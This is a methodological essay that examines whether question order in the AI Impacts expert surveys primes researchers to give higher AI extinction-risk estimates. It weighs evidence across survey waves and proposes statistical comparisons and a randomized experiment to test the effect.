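Testing the complaint about priming requires comparing people who answered the same question after reading different things. The 2023 survey included several such groups because each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, to keep the questionnaire short. Comparing answers to different wordings can't settle the complaint.

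### Assimilation and contrast

Survey researchers call it assimilation when an earlier question shifts a later answer towards it, and contrast when it shifts the answer away. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai produced both effects in an experiment published in 1991. They asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two answers was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question did, presumably because people still had their marriage in mind when they judged their lives.

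A third group also got the marriage question first, but with an introduction that presented the two questions as a pair. The correlation dropped to 0.18. This group seems to have taken the life question to mean "apart from your marriage", since people don't usually ask for the same information twice in ordinary conversation.

Effects this large are not typical. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled studies of this kind in 2005 and found that question order usually made little difference to reports of life satisfaction. But people know a lot about their own lives, so earlier questions may influence those reports less than they would influence an extinction estimate from an AI researcher who has barely thought about the subject.

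In the AI Impacts survey, assimilation would raise the estimates if questions about vastly superior machines made catastrophe more vivid. Contrast could lower them, because someone who has just rated misinformation and inequality may reserve "extremely bad" for something far worse and give it a lower probability. Respondents could also misunderstand the direct extinction question in the same way as the paired questions about marriage and life. Someone who has already put 5% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" may assume that a later question about extinction is meant to cover something new.

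Judging concrete tasks could also lower the estimates by reminding people how much machines still can't do. But in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave all but six of the 39 narrow tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so thinking about tasks may instead have made powerful AI seem close. Questions about whole occupations are more likely to have made it seem distant.

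### Dating jobs before dating full automation

The survey's closest evidence on question order comes from its two ways of asking when machines will overtake people. One group was asked directly about HLMI, and its forecast was 2047. The other group first estimated when four occupations would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last and estimated a date for that too. They then estimated when the full automation of labor would occur, and their forecast was 2116.

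The gap between the HLMI and full-automation estimates has exceeded sixty years in every wave with published results. It also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reported the 2016 medians. Among people who answered in years, those asked about HLMI put an even chance of it 40 years away, while those who first estimated dates for individual occupations put full automation 90 years away. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

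Grace concluded at the time that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues were more careful and wrote that they did not know what caused the gap. They suggested several possibilities:

- Thinking through specific examples may shift people's overall expectations.
- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".
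- People may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.
- They may take full automation to require that employers adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

Only the first of these is an order effect. The rest concern wording or how people interpreted it. The survey can't separate them from order, because everyone who estimated a date for full automation had first estimated dates for the occupations, and no one did this before estimating a date for HLMI.

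Even if question order caused the whole gap, that effect would be a poor guide to the extinction questions, because examples can shift answers about full automation and extinction in opposite directions. Full automation requires machines to master every occupation, so thinking of difficult jobs gives respondents reason to choose a later date. Someone who has just put the last occupation 80 years away can't sensibly put all occupations 40 years away. Extinction needs only one route to succeed, so examples of how it might happen should raise the estimate.

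The gap is also in predicted dates rather than risk estimates. Respondents who date occupations first tend to give later dates, which would make AI seem less threatening if it affected risk estimates at all. But the overall-impact question tells respondents to assume that HLMI exists, and a person can expect it in 2116 and still think it would be dangerous. Technically trained people gave very different answers to similar questions, which is a good reason to take order seriously but doesn't support the claim that order inflates the 5%.

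### Comparing the waves

AI Impacts changed the order of the questions between 2022 and 2023, and over the same period the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%. The lower mean fits the priming explanation well, because a smaller share of respondents had just been thinking about superhuman machines. In 2022, 371 people estimated the chance of machines vastly better than humans, equal to about two-thirds of the number who answered the overall-impact question. In 2023 the proportion was about one in ten.

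The 2016 wave undermines this explanation. Its questions came in the same order as in 2022 up to the overall-impact question, and about three in five respondents had already estimated the chance of vastly superior machines, yet its mean was 9%, the same as in 2023. The mean therefore rose by five percentage points between 2016 and 2022 with no known change in what came before the question, so something other than order can produce a difference of this size.

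The means for the direct extinction questions barely changed. The general version's mean rose by half a point, and the loss-of-control version's fell by about one. If researchers had simply become less worried, these means should have fallen too. The 2022 groups were small, but a true fall of five points in the general version would rarely have shown up as a slight rise. This is the best hint in the published results that something specific to the overall-impact question, perhaps what came before it, lowered that question's mean. It is only a hint because more than a quarter of the 2022 respondents dropped out, and those who reached the direct questions may have differed from those who left.

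Too much else changed between the waves to isolate the effect of order. The 2022 survey closed in early August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By October 2023, researchers had seen two widely publicized open letters about AI risk and extensive news coverage of regulation, which could have alarmed some and reassured others. They also forecast that HLMI would arrive 13 years earlier than respondents had predicted in 2022.

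The sample grew from two publication venues to six, but this is probably the least serious problem. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 participants who had published at the original two venues, 58% of the total, had very similar opinions to the full sample. A change of opinion in the opposite direction could have masked an order effect, or there may be no order effect.

### Tests that the existing data allow

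Comparing random groups within one wave avoids these problems, because everyone answers in the same month, after the same news. AI Impacts explains that the 2023 survey software made a new random choice at each stage, except that respondents kept the same format (years or probabilities) throughout. People who saw a particular question should therefore resemble those who did not.

Before the overall-impact question, 1,345 people rated eleven scenarios, including a catastrophe from badly set goals. The most useful comparison is between their answers and those of the roughly 1,359 people who had not seen the list. Those who saw it should have given "extremely bad" a higher probability if thinking about catastrophe raises the estimates, or a lower one if the milder scenarios create a contrast. The two effects could cancel out, so finding no difference would not prove that the list influenced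 no one.

This test could detect quite a small effect. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is an assumption. (The preprint gives 22 to 26 points for the direct questions, where the means are much higher.) The standard error of the difference between the two groups' means is then

15 × √(1/1,345 + 1/1,359) ≈ 0.6 points.

At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 1.6 percentage points here. The overall mean is 9%, so the test would usually detect a shift from about 8% to 10%.

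The well-known 5% figure is a median, however, and the test is even more powerful at detecting an effect on the median. Across both groups, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If the median among people who had not seen the list were below 5%, fewer than half of them would have given at least 5%, so more than 65% of the other group must have done so. The gap would be over 15 percentage points, about eight times its standard error. Anyone who analysed the data would almost certainly find an effect of the list large enough to account for the 5% median.

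The same approach works for other earlier questions. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 15 points for the overall-impact question and 24 points for the direct questions.

| What differed beforehand | Answer to compare | Approximate group sizes | Difference usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the eleven scenarios, or did not (2023) | Overall impact | 1,345 and 1,359 | 1.6 points |
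| Dated occupations, or dated HLMI (2023) | Overall impact | 774 and 1,714 | 1.8 points |
| Read Russell's argument, or did not (2023) | Direct extinction questions | 1,322 and 1,329 | 2.6 points |
| Estimated the chance of vastly superior machines, or did not (2022) | Overall impact | 371 and 188 | 3.8 points |

Comparing the occupations and HLMI groups would show whether thinking about real jobs lowers risk estimates as well as delaying forecasts, but only if the timing questions came first in 2023, as they did in the earlier waves. The 2022 comparison most directly tests the suspicion that questions about superhuman machines prime people to expect disaster, but it is also the weakest. The mean was higher that year, which suggests that the answers were more spread out, in which case even a four-point difference could go undetected.

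Russell's argument can be used to test for an order effect only if it came before the direct extinction question, which can be checked in the published flow chart. AI Impacts lists 1,322 answers on Russell's argument and 1,329 on how much society should prioritize safety research. The total of 2,651 almost exactly matches the 2,650 people who finished the survey, so nearly everyone who did not read the argument probably answered the safety question instead. That question mentions "long-term existential risks from AI systems". The test would then compare people who read a detailed argument about danger with people who read a brief mention of it, and could understate the argument's effect.

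A similar problem may affect the scenario list. If respondents received a question at every stage, those who did not rate the scenarios answered something else at that point, possibly the questions on what AI systems will be like in 2043, including whether they will "take actions to attain power".

Grace and colleagues' journal paper reports none of these comparisons. Adamczewski (2024) reworked the survey's data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, but to improve the forecasts of when AI will reach its milestones. His work still makes the comparisons easier to run, because he released his code for anyone to use on the data, according to a LessWrong post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

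An analyst who tries four comparisons on several outcomes will probably find a "significant" difference by chance. Researchers could guard against this if the unpublished 2024 wave kept the same random assignment. They could look for effects in the 2023 data, write down what they expect, and check it against the 2024 answers when those are published.

### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons can detect an effect that both groups share. If everyone had already estimated when machines will outperform people, and making that estimate made disaster seem more likely, both groups' answers would rise equally and show no difference. The overall-impact question is another shared influence on answers to the direct extinction questions.

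To measure the shared effect, AI Impacts would have to ask a random group about extinction before anything else. The general version suits this best, since it needs no definition of HLMI. A simple design would use three groups:

- One group answers the extinction question immediately after the welcome page.
- Another answers it after a single question about when HLMI will arrive.
- The rest answer it at the end, as in 2023.

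The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of thinking about powerful machines, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of everything else in the survey. With 900 people in each group and a standard deviation of 23 points, the experiment would usually detect a three-point difference in means. However, answering about extinction first could influence those respondents' later answers, making them unsuitable for comparison with earlier waves. AI Impacts could limit this problem by moving the question for only a tenth of respondents. With 270 people in that group and 2,430 answering at the end, the experiment would still usually detect a difference of about four points.

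All the groups should receive the same invitation, and the team should count how many people in each group open the survey but quit before finishing. Sceptics may quit a survey that begins with human extinction. That would raise the median estimate among those who stay and hide any priming in the usual version.

If people asked the extinction question first still gave a median of 5%, and were no more likely to quit the survey than people asked it later, priming could not explain the result. A median of 1% would mean that the questionnaire produces much of the concern it records. But 1% would not necessarily be the better estimate of the danger, because earlier questions can remind people of relevant considerations as well as frighten them.
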